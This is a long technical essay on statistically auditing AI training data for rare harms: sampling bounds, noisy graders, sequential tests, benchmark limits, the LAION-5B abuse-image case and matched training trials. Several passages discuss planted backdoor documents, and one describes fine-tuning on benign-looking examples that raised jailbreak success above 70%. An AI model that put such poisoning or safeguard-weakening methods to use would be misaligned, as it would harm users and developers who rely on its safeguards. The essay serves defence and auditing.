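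| Harmful documents in the batch | Chance that a sample of 3,000 misses all of them, batch of 1 million | The same, batch of 10 million | Needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every 1,000 | 5% | 5% | About 3,000 documents |
| 250 | 47% | 93% | 1.2% of the batch |
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.97% | 95% of the batch |

In the batch of 10 million, 1.2% is about 119,000 documents, which would take one person a year to read. The developer's criterion for a planted backdoor is stricter, because it allows 25 documents and a 1% chance of a false pass. To meet it by random sampling, graders would have to read about 1.7 million documents (17% of the batch), which would take one person 14 years.

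The developer also has to choose what belongs in one batch. Dodge and Romig advise against putting products in the same lot if they are likely to differ in quality. If 100,000 of the 10 million documents come from a single web forum, 5% of the forum's pages are abusive, and the rest of the batch is clean, then one in 2,000 documents in the whole batch is abusive, which is within the limit. The third plan would still stop the batch 61% of the time, and the developer might discard 10 million documents because of a forum that supplied 1% of them. If the developer treats the forum as a separate batch, a sample of 59 of its pages has a 95% chance of containing at least one abusive page, and the developer can drop the forum and keep everything else.

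A bound calculated from a sample applies to the whole batch, including the sample. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) shows that the plans in ISO 2859-2, an international sampling standard, don't limit the risk that the remaining items are bad after the sample is removed. If 10 of 1,000 documents are harmful and the developer sets aside 300 clean ones as test material, the harm rate in the remaining 700 rises from 1% to 1.4%. Setting aside 3,000 documents out of 10 million makes a negligible difference.

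### Items that resemble each other

The formulas so far assume that the developer draws each document separately from the whole batch. It may be easier to pick 120 websites at random and read 25 pages from each. But pages from one site tend to be alike, so after ten clean pages, an eleventh from the same site adds little information.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation within groups. Rho is 0 if pages from the same site are no more alike than pages from different sites, and 1 if each site's pages are all harmful or all harmless. With 25 pages per site and a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 3,000 pages then carry about as much information as 880 independently sampled pages, and finding no harmful pages rules out only rates above about one in 295.

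Kaur warns that this calculation is an approximation, and warns against using the reduced sample size in the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent tests. A better method is the beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from group to group. If the batch's harm rate is exactly one in 1,000, the chance of a clean sample in this example is 5% if the pages are independent, 41% under the design-effect approximation and 23% under the beta-binomial model. The approximation is too pessimistic here, giving nearly twice the beta-binomial figure, but ignoring the grouping would understate that figure by a factor of more than four.

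For a batch in storage, the simplest solution is to draw individual documents at random from the whole batch. The original formula then holds however similar the documents are. This isn't possible for tests of a model when the testers have written a few templates and varied the wording. A hundred versions of one request for a poison recipe may all succeed or all fail. Kaur also points out that an expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each in response to the last answer, has run only one trial. A second independent trial would require a fresh attempt by someone with no knowledge of the first.

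Klie and colleagues apply the same principle to labelled data. When people mark names in text, one confusing sentence can cause several errors, so the inspector should sample and count whole sentences. When people mark objects in pictures, the inspector should preferably sample and count whole images.

### Graders that make mistakes

The developer could have software grade all 10 million documents. The grader might flag 90% of harmful documents (its sensitivity) and leave 99.9% of harmless ones unflagged (its specificity). If one document in 10,000 is harmful, the batch contains 1,000 harmful documents and the grader flags 900 of them. It also flags 9,999 harmless documents, or one in 1,000. Only about 8% of the flags are correct, and using the share of flagged documents as an estimate of the harm rate would overstate it by a factor of about 11.

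If the developer knows how often the grader errs, it can correct the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the usual correction, which takes its name from Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978. Let h be the true harm rate, f the share of documents flagged, s the sensitivity and t the specificity. Flags come from harmful documents that the grader catches and from harmless ones that it gets wrong:

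f = s × h + (1 − t) × (1 − h)

Solving for h gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

h = (f + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

In the example, f is 0.00109. Subtracting the false-flag rate of 0.001 leaves 0.00009, and dividing by 0.899 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000.

This correction is fragile for rare harms because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the developer believed the specificity was 0.9989 instead of 0.999, it would calculate a negative harm rate. Suppose it measures specificity by having people check 10,000 harmless documents, and they find that the grader flagged 10 of them. The exact 95% interval runs from about 5 to 18 false flags per 10,000, or roughly 5,000 to 18,000 in the whole batch. That range is much wider than the 900 correct flags, so the developer couldn't reliably estimate how many flags were correct.

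*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether films and products recommended by other models were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), people had checked a grader on 164 examples and measured a specificity of 96.8%. The corrected rate would therefore have been negative whenever the grader flagged fewer than 3.2% of items, so the researchers set it to zero in those cases. To account for uncertainty in both the grader's error rates and the sample of items, they calculated their intervals by repeatedly redrawing the error rates and whole groups of related items.

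A grader that flags almost nothing is worse, because the formula then has nothing to correct. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic judge found no defects in a batch of conversations with software agents, but human reviewers confirmed 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction is also unreliable when s + t − 1 is small, because the formula divides by that number. The number is zero for a grader that flags documents at random. The correction can work well for more common harms if the developer reports its uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to choose items for human labelling that narrows it.

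At a gate for rare harms, the developer can largely avoid the subtraction by having people check every flag. With a specificity of 99.9%, a sample of 2,995 documents produces about three false flags, which people can check in a few minutes. Checking flags doesn't find the harmful documents that the grader missed. If the grader's sensitivity is 90%, it flags only nine in ten harmful documents on average, so the developer needs 3,328 documents without a confirmed failure instead of 2,995.

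The grader's sensitivity is itself an estimate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson formula to the share of harmful items a grader misses. If the grader misses 10 of 100 known harmful documents, the true share it misses could be as high as 16.4%. Allowing for that raises the sample size to about 3,580 and adds a second 5% risk, that the sensitivity is even lower. The calculation also assumes that the 100 documents are a random selection of the kind of harmful documents in the batch. If the developer wrote obvious examples instead, the grader will do worse on real ones. Graders may also disagree about what counts as harm, and automatic image graders can differ tenfold in the harm rate they report.

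### Looking at the results early

A sampling plan's error rates hold only if the developer follows the plan. Suppose a developer plans to sample 2,995 documents and allow no failures, but the grader finds one abusive document. A plan with 4,743 documents would have allowed one failure, so the developer extends the sample to that size and accepts the batch if no more failures turn up. This gives the batch a second way to pass, which raises the chance of accepting a batch with a failure rate exactly at the limit from 5% to 7.6%. If the developer would also extend the sample to 6,295 documents with two failures allowed, the chance is 9.4%. Drawing a fresh sample after a failure raises the chance similarly.

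Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks an ordinary significance test after every observation, and stops as soon as it gives the desired result, is certain to get that result eventually, even when it is false.

One solution is to plan for a second sample in advance. In Dodge and Romig's double sampling, the inspector accepts the lot if the first sample has few defects, rejects it if there are many, and takes a second sample if the number is in between. The overall chance of accepting a bad lot stays at the chosen level because Dodge and Romig set the acceptance numbers to account for both samples.

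A sequential test lets the developer decide after each document whether to accept the batch, reject it or keep testing. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version in the 1940s. The developer keeps a running score of how many times more probable the results so far are from a good batch than from a bad one. Suppose one in 10,000 documents is abusive in a good batch and one in 1,000 in a bad batch. The score starts at 1, each clean document multiplies it by about 1.0009, and each abusive document divides it by 10. The developer accepts the batch if the score reaches 20 and rejects it if the score falls to 1/20.

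The threshold of 20 keeps the chance of a false pass at 5% or below. If the batch is bad, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. His chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however he bets and however often he counts his money. Statisticians call a test anytime-valid if its error limit holds no matter how often the tester checks the score.

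If the first 3,327 documents checked are all clean, the developer can accept the batch. Each abusive document found raises the number needed for acceptance by 2,557. Two abusive documents within about the first 1,790 are enough to reject the batch. Testing a good batch takes about 4,300 documents on average, compared with 6,295 under the fixed plan that met the same requirements.

A sequential test reduces the sample size more when the batch is clearly bad. Klie and colleagues simulated 1,000 inspections of CoNLL 2003, a news dataset with labelling errors in 6.4% of its sentences. They counted an error rate of 1% as good and 3% as bad. A fixed plan needed 585 sentences, while a sequential one needed 92 on average. For a collection of film reviews with an error rate of 2%, midway between those rates, the fixed plan needed 682 and the sequential one averaged 462. A sequential test can run for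 a very long time in that middle range, so Klie and colleagues recommend stopping once it reaches the size of the fixed sample and using the fixed plan's acceptance number to decide.

Zhou and colleagues let the tester choose each new query based on earlier answers, which is how people usually look for weaknesses. Their method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. But a tester who seeks out difficult queries learns nothing about the average harm rate. The method instead tests whether the system performs below a set standard on some sizeable group of queries. If the tester finds no such group, the result shows only that this tester's search failed to find one, possibly because the tester was weak.

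### What public benchmarks can establish

In July 2026 Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight public test suites that developers use to measure safety. The work is a preprint from the research group of APIsec, a security company, but readers can check the arithmetic. For example, a model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 has a 59% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of giving no harmful response to the 520 prompts in AdvBench.

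The table shows how many independent tests Kaur requires without a harmful response for each claim. The claims about odds compare an unsafe model at the stated harm rate with a safe one at half that rate.

| Claim after a clean test | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below some upper limit, at 95% confidence | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
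| The odds that the model is unsafe have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, so a clean result on any of them is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%. None is large enough to exclude a rate of one in 1,000. A clean result on the largest, which has 2,100 questions, excludes rates above one in 701, while a clean result on AdvBench excludes rates above one in 174. Developers who report only that they observed no harmful responses leave readers to guess at these limits, although they have the numbers to state them.

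Whether a single failure suggests that a model is safe or unsafe also depends on the harm rates being compared. Suppose a model gives one harmful response to the 520 AdvBench prompts. If an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1% and a safe one has a rate of 0.5%, this result is evidence that the model is safe, since a model at 1% would usually have given about five harmful responses. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is about 1.5 times as likely to come from an unsafe model as from a safe one.

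Kaur's comparison has weaknesses, most of which Kaur acknowledges in the preprint. It puts suites with different purposes on one scale. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts to test whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so a clean result on either is weak evidence of how often a model gives harmful answers. Kaur also treats the prompts as independent, although many suites contain variations on a few templates.

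The prompts may also differ from what users send. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the suites resemble deliberate attacks. Without that evidence, a developer with a clean AdvBench result can claim a harm rate below one in 174 only for prompts like those in AdvBench.

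## Finding harmful items too rare for a random sample

A random sample of ordinary size will usually miss 250 planted documents in a batch of 10 million. To find items this rare, the developer has to use what it already knows about them, such as a list of known examples or a classifier that recognises their usual features. Software can then search the whole batch, and people read only the documents it flags. Because those documents don't represent the batch, the developer needs further steps to estimate how many harmful documents the batch contains and how many the search missed.

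### Matching known items

The easiest step is to look for items that somebody has already identified as harmful. Software can turn any file into a hash, a short string of characters that is the same for every identical copy. The developer can then compare the hashes of its files with a list of hashes of known harmful ones. Nobody has to open a file, and the organisation that keeps the list doesn't have to share the harmful material. This matters most for child sexual abuse images, which are illegal to possess.

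A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, changes completely if the file changes at all, so it misses a copy that somebody has resized or cropped. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when an image changes slightly, so software can find altered copies by looking for hashes that are close to each other. Microsoft's PhotoDNA works this way. It occasionally matches an innocent image, so people need to check its matches.

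For text, the developer can hash overlapping sequences of words instead of whole documents, which also finds documents that copy only a passage. However, matching finds only material that is already on the list of known harmful items. It can find a well-known manual for making explosives, but not a document that an attacker wrote last week to plant a backdoor.

### Classifiers and keyword rules

To find harmful items that are on no list, the developer can run a classifier that scores every document, or write rules that flag certain words and formats. Both methods produce many false positives. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) used a Microsoft tool that detects personal data, and it flagged random strings of digits as identity numbers. They counted only the items they had confirmed by eye.

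Suppose a classifier for abusive text flags 100,000 of the 10 million documents. Graders check a random 1,000 of the flagged documents and find that 200 are abusive. About 20,000 of the flagged documents are therefore abusive (95% interval about 17,600 to 22,600). The developer's criterion allows one abusive document in 1,000, or 10,000 in the batch, so the batch fails as it stands.

The developer can discard everything the classifier flagged, which is far less expensive than having people check every flag. This loses about 80,000 harmless documents, less than 1% of the batch. Whether the other 9.9 million documents meet the criterion depends on what the classifier missed.

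### Weighting the results back to the whole batch

Instead of treating every flag alike, the developer can sample documents more heavily the higher they score. It can still estimate the total for the whole batch if it records the probability with which each document could enter the sample. A document that had a one in 100 chance of selection stands for 100 documents, and one that had a one in 990 chance stands for 990. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which two statisticians published in 1952, adds up these weights for the harmful documents in the sample:

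estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if document i is harmful and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the document's probability of selection. In the example, the developer checks 1,000 of the 100,000 flagged documents, so each has a weight of 100, and the 200 abusive ones add up to 20,000. If the developer also checks 10,000 of the 9.9 million unflagged documents, each of those has a weight of 990. A single abusive document among them would raise the estimate from 20,000 to 20,990.

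This makes much better use of the graders' time. A plain random sample of the same size, also 11,000 documents, would contain about 22 abusive ones, enough to estimate the total to within about 42%. Checking 1,000 flagged documents is enough to estimate the number of abusive documents among all those flagged to within about 12%.

The Horvitz-Thompson estimate is unbiased, which means it is correct on average over repeated samples. This holds even if the classifier is poor, as long as every document has some chance of selection. But a developer usually draws only one sample, and the estimate from that sample can be far from the true number. Suppose that 100 harmful documents are all among the 9.9 million unflagged ones, and the developer samples 10,000 of those at random. There is about a 90% chance that the sample contains no harmful documents, which gives an estimate of zero. Most of the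 other possible samples contain one, which gives an estimate of 990.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest, a site where people save and share images, has used this approach every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. It measures prevalence, defined as the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy, so an image with a million views counts a million times as much as an image with one.

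The system gives each item a sampling weight:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views, and s is a risk score from the classifiers Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. The exponents ν (nu) and γ (gamma) control how strongly views and risk affect the chance of selection. Pinterest sets both to 1 in production. The small constant ε (epsilon) keeps every item's chance above zero. An item without a score yet gets a typical one, such as the day's median.

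To draw a sample of m items from tens of millions, the software generates a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −log(U)/w, where w is the item's weight, and keeps the m items with the smallest results. A higher weight makes an item more likely to be kept. The computer holds at most m items in memory, and the largest result it keeps is enough to calculate each item's approximate probability of selection.

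The estimate then corrects for the items' unequal chances of selection. Dobi and colleagues use the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, a close relative of Horvitz-Thompson for samples in which the same item can appear more than once. They divide each sampled item's views by its probability of selection in a single draw, then calculate what share of the resulting total belongs to violating items. With Pinterest's settings, the view counts cancel out and each sampled item has a weight of 1/(s + ε), so an item with a risk score of 0.9 counts about a ninth as much as one with a score of 0.1.

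Across three policies, sampling with the risk score produced a share of violating items 6 to 11 times as large as sampling by views alone. But relying too heavily on the score can make estimates less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated this by drawing samples of 10,000 from an artificial population of 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating. Raising γ, which controls how strongly the score affects sampling, from 0 to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. With γ at 4, the share reached 20%, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1. A few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated each estimate, so the 10,000 items provided about as much information as 100 equally weighted ones. The researchers recommend using the smallest γ that yields enough violating items.

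Making the simulated risk score much less accurate left the estimates within 0.3% of the true value on average but made the intervals 63% wider. A developer can therefore use a mediocre classifier to choose what to check, but needs a larger sample to get equally precise estimates.

A language model labels the sampled items. It receives the image or video frames, the accompanying text and an expert-reviewed policy description, and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. This costs about 95% less than human review. The daily sample ranges from 10,000 to 100,000 items in the configurations the paper lists.

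When a harm is rare, false flags are the main threat to the measurement, so Pinterest writes its prompts to limit them. Before measuring a policy, it compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people check a random part of each day's sample. This part comes from the same weighted sample because the model may make more mistakes on risky or popular content than on content in general. Pinterest also keeps retesting the model on examples that experts have labelled.

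These checks are necessary because language models grade content differently. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 percentage points less of the violating content than a single trained reviewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4 points more. Replacing one model with the other could look like a sudden change in what users see. When the measured rate jumps, Pinterest relabels the same items and asks experts to examine those that influenced the estimate most.

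Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, so outsiders can check the method only through the simulation. A developer that used the system to accept or reject batches of data would also need to handle label errors more strictly. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate, and applies the correction for grader error once false flags make up about a tenth of that rate. A steady error of that size hardly matters for noticing changes, but it could affect whether a batch passes. To apply the weights to training data, the developer could replace views with the number of times each document appears in training, or set ν to zero to count each document once.

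### Sampling what the search left behind

After discarding the flagged documents, the developer draws a random sample of the rest, called the remainder sample. If graders read 10,000 of the 9.9 million unflagged documents and find nothing harmful, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that the harm rate among all 9.9 million is below about one in 3,300. This comfortably meets the criterion for abusive text.

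The same result does little to rule out planted documents. A rate of one in 3,300 among the 9.9 million unflagged documents would mean nearly 3,000 documents, 12 times the number that was enough to plant a backdoor. To meet the developer's stricter criterion for planted documents, graders would have to read about 1.7 million of the unflagged documents. They would have to read about as many without the filter, because it removes only 1% of the batch.

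Lawyers use the same check, which they call an elusion test. A party to a large lawsuit may have to hand over every relevant document out of millions, so it uses software to separate the probably relevant ones from the rest. Before setting the rest aside, lawyers read a random sample of it to estimate the elusion rate, which is the percentage of the set-aside documents that are relevant.

A low elusion rate doesn't show that the search worked. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 harmful documents and a classifier flags 100,000 documents, none of them harmful. A sample of 10,000 from the remainder would still contain no harmful documents about 36% of the time, because they are so rare. The developer should compare what the search may have missed with what it found. In the earlier example, the classifier caught at least 17,600 abusive documents and missed fewer than 3,000, so it found at least about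 86% of them.

The graders of the remainder sample, whether people or software, must also be able to recognise harmful documents that the classifier misses. If the developer uses the same language model for both jobs, it will miss the same documents both times. When graders find a harmful document in the remainder, the developer can write a rule for the kind of harm the classifier missed, search again and draw a new remainder sample.

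A developer can test a search for planted documents by planting some of its own. If it hides 100 backdoor documents in the batch and the search finds them all, the developer can be 95% confident that the search misses fewer than about 3% of documents like these. An attacker may write a different kind of document, so someone who doesn't know how the search works should write the test documents.

### Estimating misses from two detectors

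The developer can also estimate how many harmful items it missed by running two different detectors and comparing what they find. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and later checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that detector A finds 600 harmful documents and detector B finds 500, after people have removed the false flags, and that 300 documents appear in both sets. A found 300 of the 500 documents that B found, or 60%. If A also found 60% of all harmful documents, there must be 1,000 in total. In general:

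estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Together the detectors found 800 different documents, so about 200 remain.

The formula assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that A is no more likely to find a document if B finds it. This is rarely true, because documents obvious to one detector tend to be obvious to another. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 harmful documents are obvious and the rest are subtle, and that each detector finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 500 documents, with 410 in common, and the formula estimates about 610 in total. The developer would think it had missed about 20 documents when it had missed 410.

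If the detectors specialise in different kinds of document, they overlap too little, and the estimate is too high rather than too low. The developer can reduce both errors by pairing detectors that work in different ways, but it can't tell from the overlap alone whether they are independent. Documents that an attacker has designed to look harmless will probably get past both. The developer should therefore keep searching if the estimate of missed items is high, but a low estimate is weak evidence that the search is complete.

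### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. The German non-profit LAION compiled it from Common Crawl, and developers trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on parts of it. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way* estimates that a full-time worker who looked at each image for one second would need 781 years to see them all.

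In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the LAION index included links to many hundreds of known child sexual abuse images. Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, explained the search to Hendrix (2023) in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. His team submitted links to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images so that Stanford never had to download them. PhotoDNA accepted five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking the whole index would have taken 37 years, so the team started with the images that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe.

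The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, checked the matches. The team then searched for the images most similar to each confirmed one by comparing the lists of numbers that an image model uses to represent their content. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 matches in one segment of the index led to 2,773 similar images. PhotoDNA matched 88 of the 1,954 that were still online, or about one in 22. The team also ran a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, to find images that were not on any list of known material, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre. It also compared the cryptographic hashes in the index with a US list of known images.

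404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the search found 3,226 suspected entries and that outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) adds that the team examined over 32 million entries and considered its total a significant undercount.

These figures can't be scaled up to the whole index, because the team deliberately examined the most suspicious entries. Multiplying the rate of 1,008 in 32 million by the size of the index would therefore give a misleading total of about 184,000. The count of 1,008 is also incomplete, because about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead and it did not examine most of the index. Thiel told Hendrix that his gut feeling was two to five times what he had found. Randomly sampling the rest of the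 index would not have settled the total, since even 10 million clean images would have been consistent with up to about 1,750 more illegal ones.

LAION had filtered the data before publishing it, partly with keywords. Thiel criticised some of the keywords, such as "underaged", because people who post abuse images do not label them that way. He argued that a child safety organisation could have helped LAION remove every known abuse image while it was compiling the index.

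LAION (2024) withdrew the index on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later. It had obtained 16.2 million hashes of known or suspected abuse images and their web addresses from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, and about 3,100 from Thiel. It compared them with hashes it had calculated for its own images in 2023, so nobody had to visit the links. The Canadian list matched 1,129 entries, the British list 18 and Thiel's 1,714. Some entries matched more than one list, so there were 2,236 different links to remove.

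LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands. It is an upper bound only on links to listed images, and many of those links were probably dead. It does not cover unlisted images or altered copies that an exact hash would miss. Applying the two-detector formula to the Canadian and Stanford lists gives a total of roughly 3,100. This is probably too low even for listed images, because Thiel had used the Canadian centre's data, so the two lists overlap more than independent ones would.

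As a further precaution, LAION removed about 65 million entries that had suspicious keywords and also scored above 0.95 on its classifier for unsafe images. In a stricter version, it lowered the threshold to 0.45 and removed 176 million entries, or 3% of the index. The known images mostly scored above 0.95, but Thiel had supplied hashes for 92 that scored lower, which the 0.95 threshold alone would have missed.

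### Personal data in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues examined DataComp CommonPool, a similar index of 12.8 billion images and captions that researchers released in 2023. They downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million entries, so each item they found stood for about 1,000 in the whole index. The images included credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates.

To count résumés, they extracted the text from every image and searched it for words such as "resume" and "cover letter". This produced 3,634 images that they could download. After discarding illegible and obviously fake documents, they had 805. They then looked for a public profile that matched each résumé on at least three details, such as a job title and a university, and confirmed 168 real people. Scaled up, that is 168,000 résumés, with a 95% interval of 136,000 to 200,000. (They widened the interval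 to allow for having made several estimates at once.)

The true number is probably higher, because the search relied on English keywords and about a fifth of the links no longer worked. Many of the 637 résumés not matched to a profile may also belong to real people. The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, and may be slightly too narrow because some images appear more than once.

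CommonPool's creators tried to protect privacy by running a face detector over every image and blurring the faces it found. Hong and colleagues tested this by running a different detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none. People checked these images and confirmed real human faces in 854, while the rest showed drawings or no face. This implies that the blurring missed faces in between 100 million and 119 million images across the whole index.

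Both detectors found faces in about 17,600 of the 100,000 images. If nearly all of those faces were real, the original detector missed about one in 20 of the images in which Rekognition correctly found a face. Even that small error rate can leave 100 million people's faces visible, or somewhat fewer if some people appear repeatedly. The actual rate is probably higher, because many of the missed faces were tiny and Rekognition likely missed others like them.

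Scaling up works here because résumés and faces are common enough to appear many times in the sample. Even a sample of 12.8 million entries is too small for rarer items. If Hong and colleagues had found no examples of a type of document, the whole index could still have contained about 3,000 of them.

### Removing items after publication

Removing harmful items from a published dataset protects people who download it later. It can also help people who already have a copy, if they remove the same items. LAION advises them to compare their copy with Re-LAION-5B and delete every entry missing from the new version.

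Thiel warned Hendrix that the comparison is risky, because a public record of the exact links removed would be a directory of abuse images. LAION addressed this by removing tens of millions of other entries at the same time, so the 2,236 links make up about one in 29,000 of the 65 million deletions. CommonPool's privacy measure created a similar problem. To let users blur the faces, its creators published the position of every face they had detected, but anyone can switch off the blurring and use the positions to extract the faces.

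Because both datasets contain links instead of images, websites can also stop future downloads by taking the images down. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the researchers passed the links they found to child protection organisations for this purpose. Taking the images down doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and the captions stay in the index. It also makes later investigation harder, because investigators can no longer check a removed image that a model may have trained on.

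Cleaning the dataset does not change models already trained on it. Thiel estimated there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION-5B, and said that most of the harm came from the models, not the dataset. When he spoke to Hendrix, ten days after LAION withdrew its index, he knew of no platform that had removed any of these models.

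## Testing data by training a small model on it

A grader who reads a batch learns what each document contains, but not how training on all of them will change a model. The 200 one-sided economics answers described earlier each passed a content filter, yet training on them together shifted a model's politics. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas et al., 2026) describes a similar result from He et al. (2024), who fine-tuned a model on 100 examples that contained nothing harmful. Many were lists and maths questions, and all were chosen for how they would change the model's weights. Attempts to get round the model's refusals then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples.

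A developer can look for such effects by training a small model on the batch and testing how that model behaves before training the full-size one.

### Running a matched trial

The developer trains two versions of the small model. One learns from existing, approved data plus the batch, and the other from the same existing data plus an equal amount of other approved data. The developer uses the same design, settings and number of training steps for both, and runs the same tests on them. If their behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the batch caused the difference.

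Leaving the batch out of the second version without replacing it would give that model less data, which alone might change its behavior. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool, so that both models saw the same number of examples.

Two runs on identical data also differ, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Friedrich and colleagues trained five image generators on data without unsafe images and five on data with 1.21% unsafe images, using a different seed each time. The models trained without unsafe images produced between 14.5% and 19.3% unsafe pictures on average, and the others between 21.6% and 22.0%. A developer with one run of each could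 have measured a gap from about 2 to 7 points. These ranges are approximate, because the first row of figures in the published results is identical to the first column, probably by mistake. Developers who use public models for such comparisons should check the seeds too. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that one set of models, released as having different starting weights, had not been given different seeds for those weights.

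In the running example, the criterion for political slant allows a shift of 2 percentage points, with a 5% chance of a false pass. Suppose the developer trains each version k times, and the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of s. The margin of error on the difference between the two averages is

t × s × √(2/k)

where t comes from Student's t distribution with 2k − 2 degrees of freedom, which allows for the fact that s is itself an estimate. The batch passes if the measured shift, in either direction, plus this margin is no more than 2 points. If s is 1 point, the results are as follows.

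| Runs of each version | Margin of error | Largest measured shift that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 points | None |
| 3 | 1.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |

With two runs, the batch fails even if the measured shift is zero. With five runs, a batch that has no effect passes roughly 80% of the time, and with ten it nearly always passes.

Training a small model on the data can cost much less than the $200,000 cost of a false stop. Friedrich and colleagues used about 2,581 hours of processor time for 21 of their runs, or about 123 hours each. At an assumed $3 an hour, ten such runs would cost less than $4,000, although trials with large language models cost far more.

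The developer should also train a copy of the small model on data containing a known amount of harmful material. If the test can't detect the effect of that material, a clean result for the batch is weak evidence that the batch is safe.

### Different doses of unsafe images

Friedrich and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of how a model's behaviour changes with the share of harmful data in its training set. They trained four versions of an image generator with 1.2 billion weights on collections in which 0%, 0.6%, 1.21% and 9.6% of the images were unsafe. After 100,000 training steps, they gave each version 4,000 prompts, about nine-tenths of them designed to provoke unsafe output. The shares of unsafe images produced were 15.6%, 18.4%, 20.0% and 25.4%, respectively.

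Making 1.21% of the images unsafe added 4.4 points, and raising that share eightfold, to 9.6%, added only another 5.4. A developer that exaggerates the share in a trial to make the effect easier to see can therefore underestimate the effect of a smaller share. If it tested only the 9.6% collection, it would measure a rise of 9.8 points. Scaling that down in proportion would predict a rise of 1.2 points at 1.21%, less than a third of the real one.

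Training for longer made little difference. When the researchers trained the 0.6% version for twice as many steps, and so used each unsafe image twice as often, its rate rose from 18.4% to 18.8%. The amount of each kind of unsafe image did not reliably predict its effect either. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the 1.21% collection but accounted for 0.8 points of the increase, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points.

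Even the generator whose training data had been cleaned of unsafe images produced many unsafe pictures. The grader used to clean the data might have missed some, since four automatic graders flagged 1.2%, 1.7%, 2.4% and 12.8% of the same 7.94 million images as unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues therefore removed every image that any of the four had flagged and trained the generator again. On the full set of 10,000 prompts, the share of unsafe pictures it produced dropped only from 16.6% to 13.6%. They conclude that the generator can combine elements it learned from safe pictures into an unsafe one.

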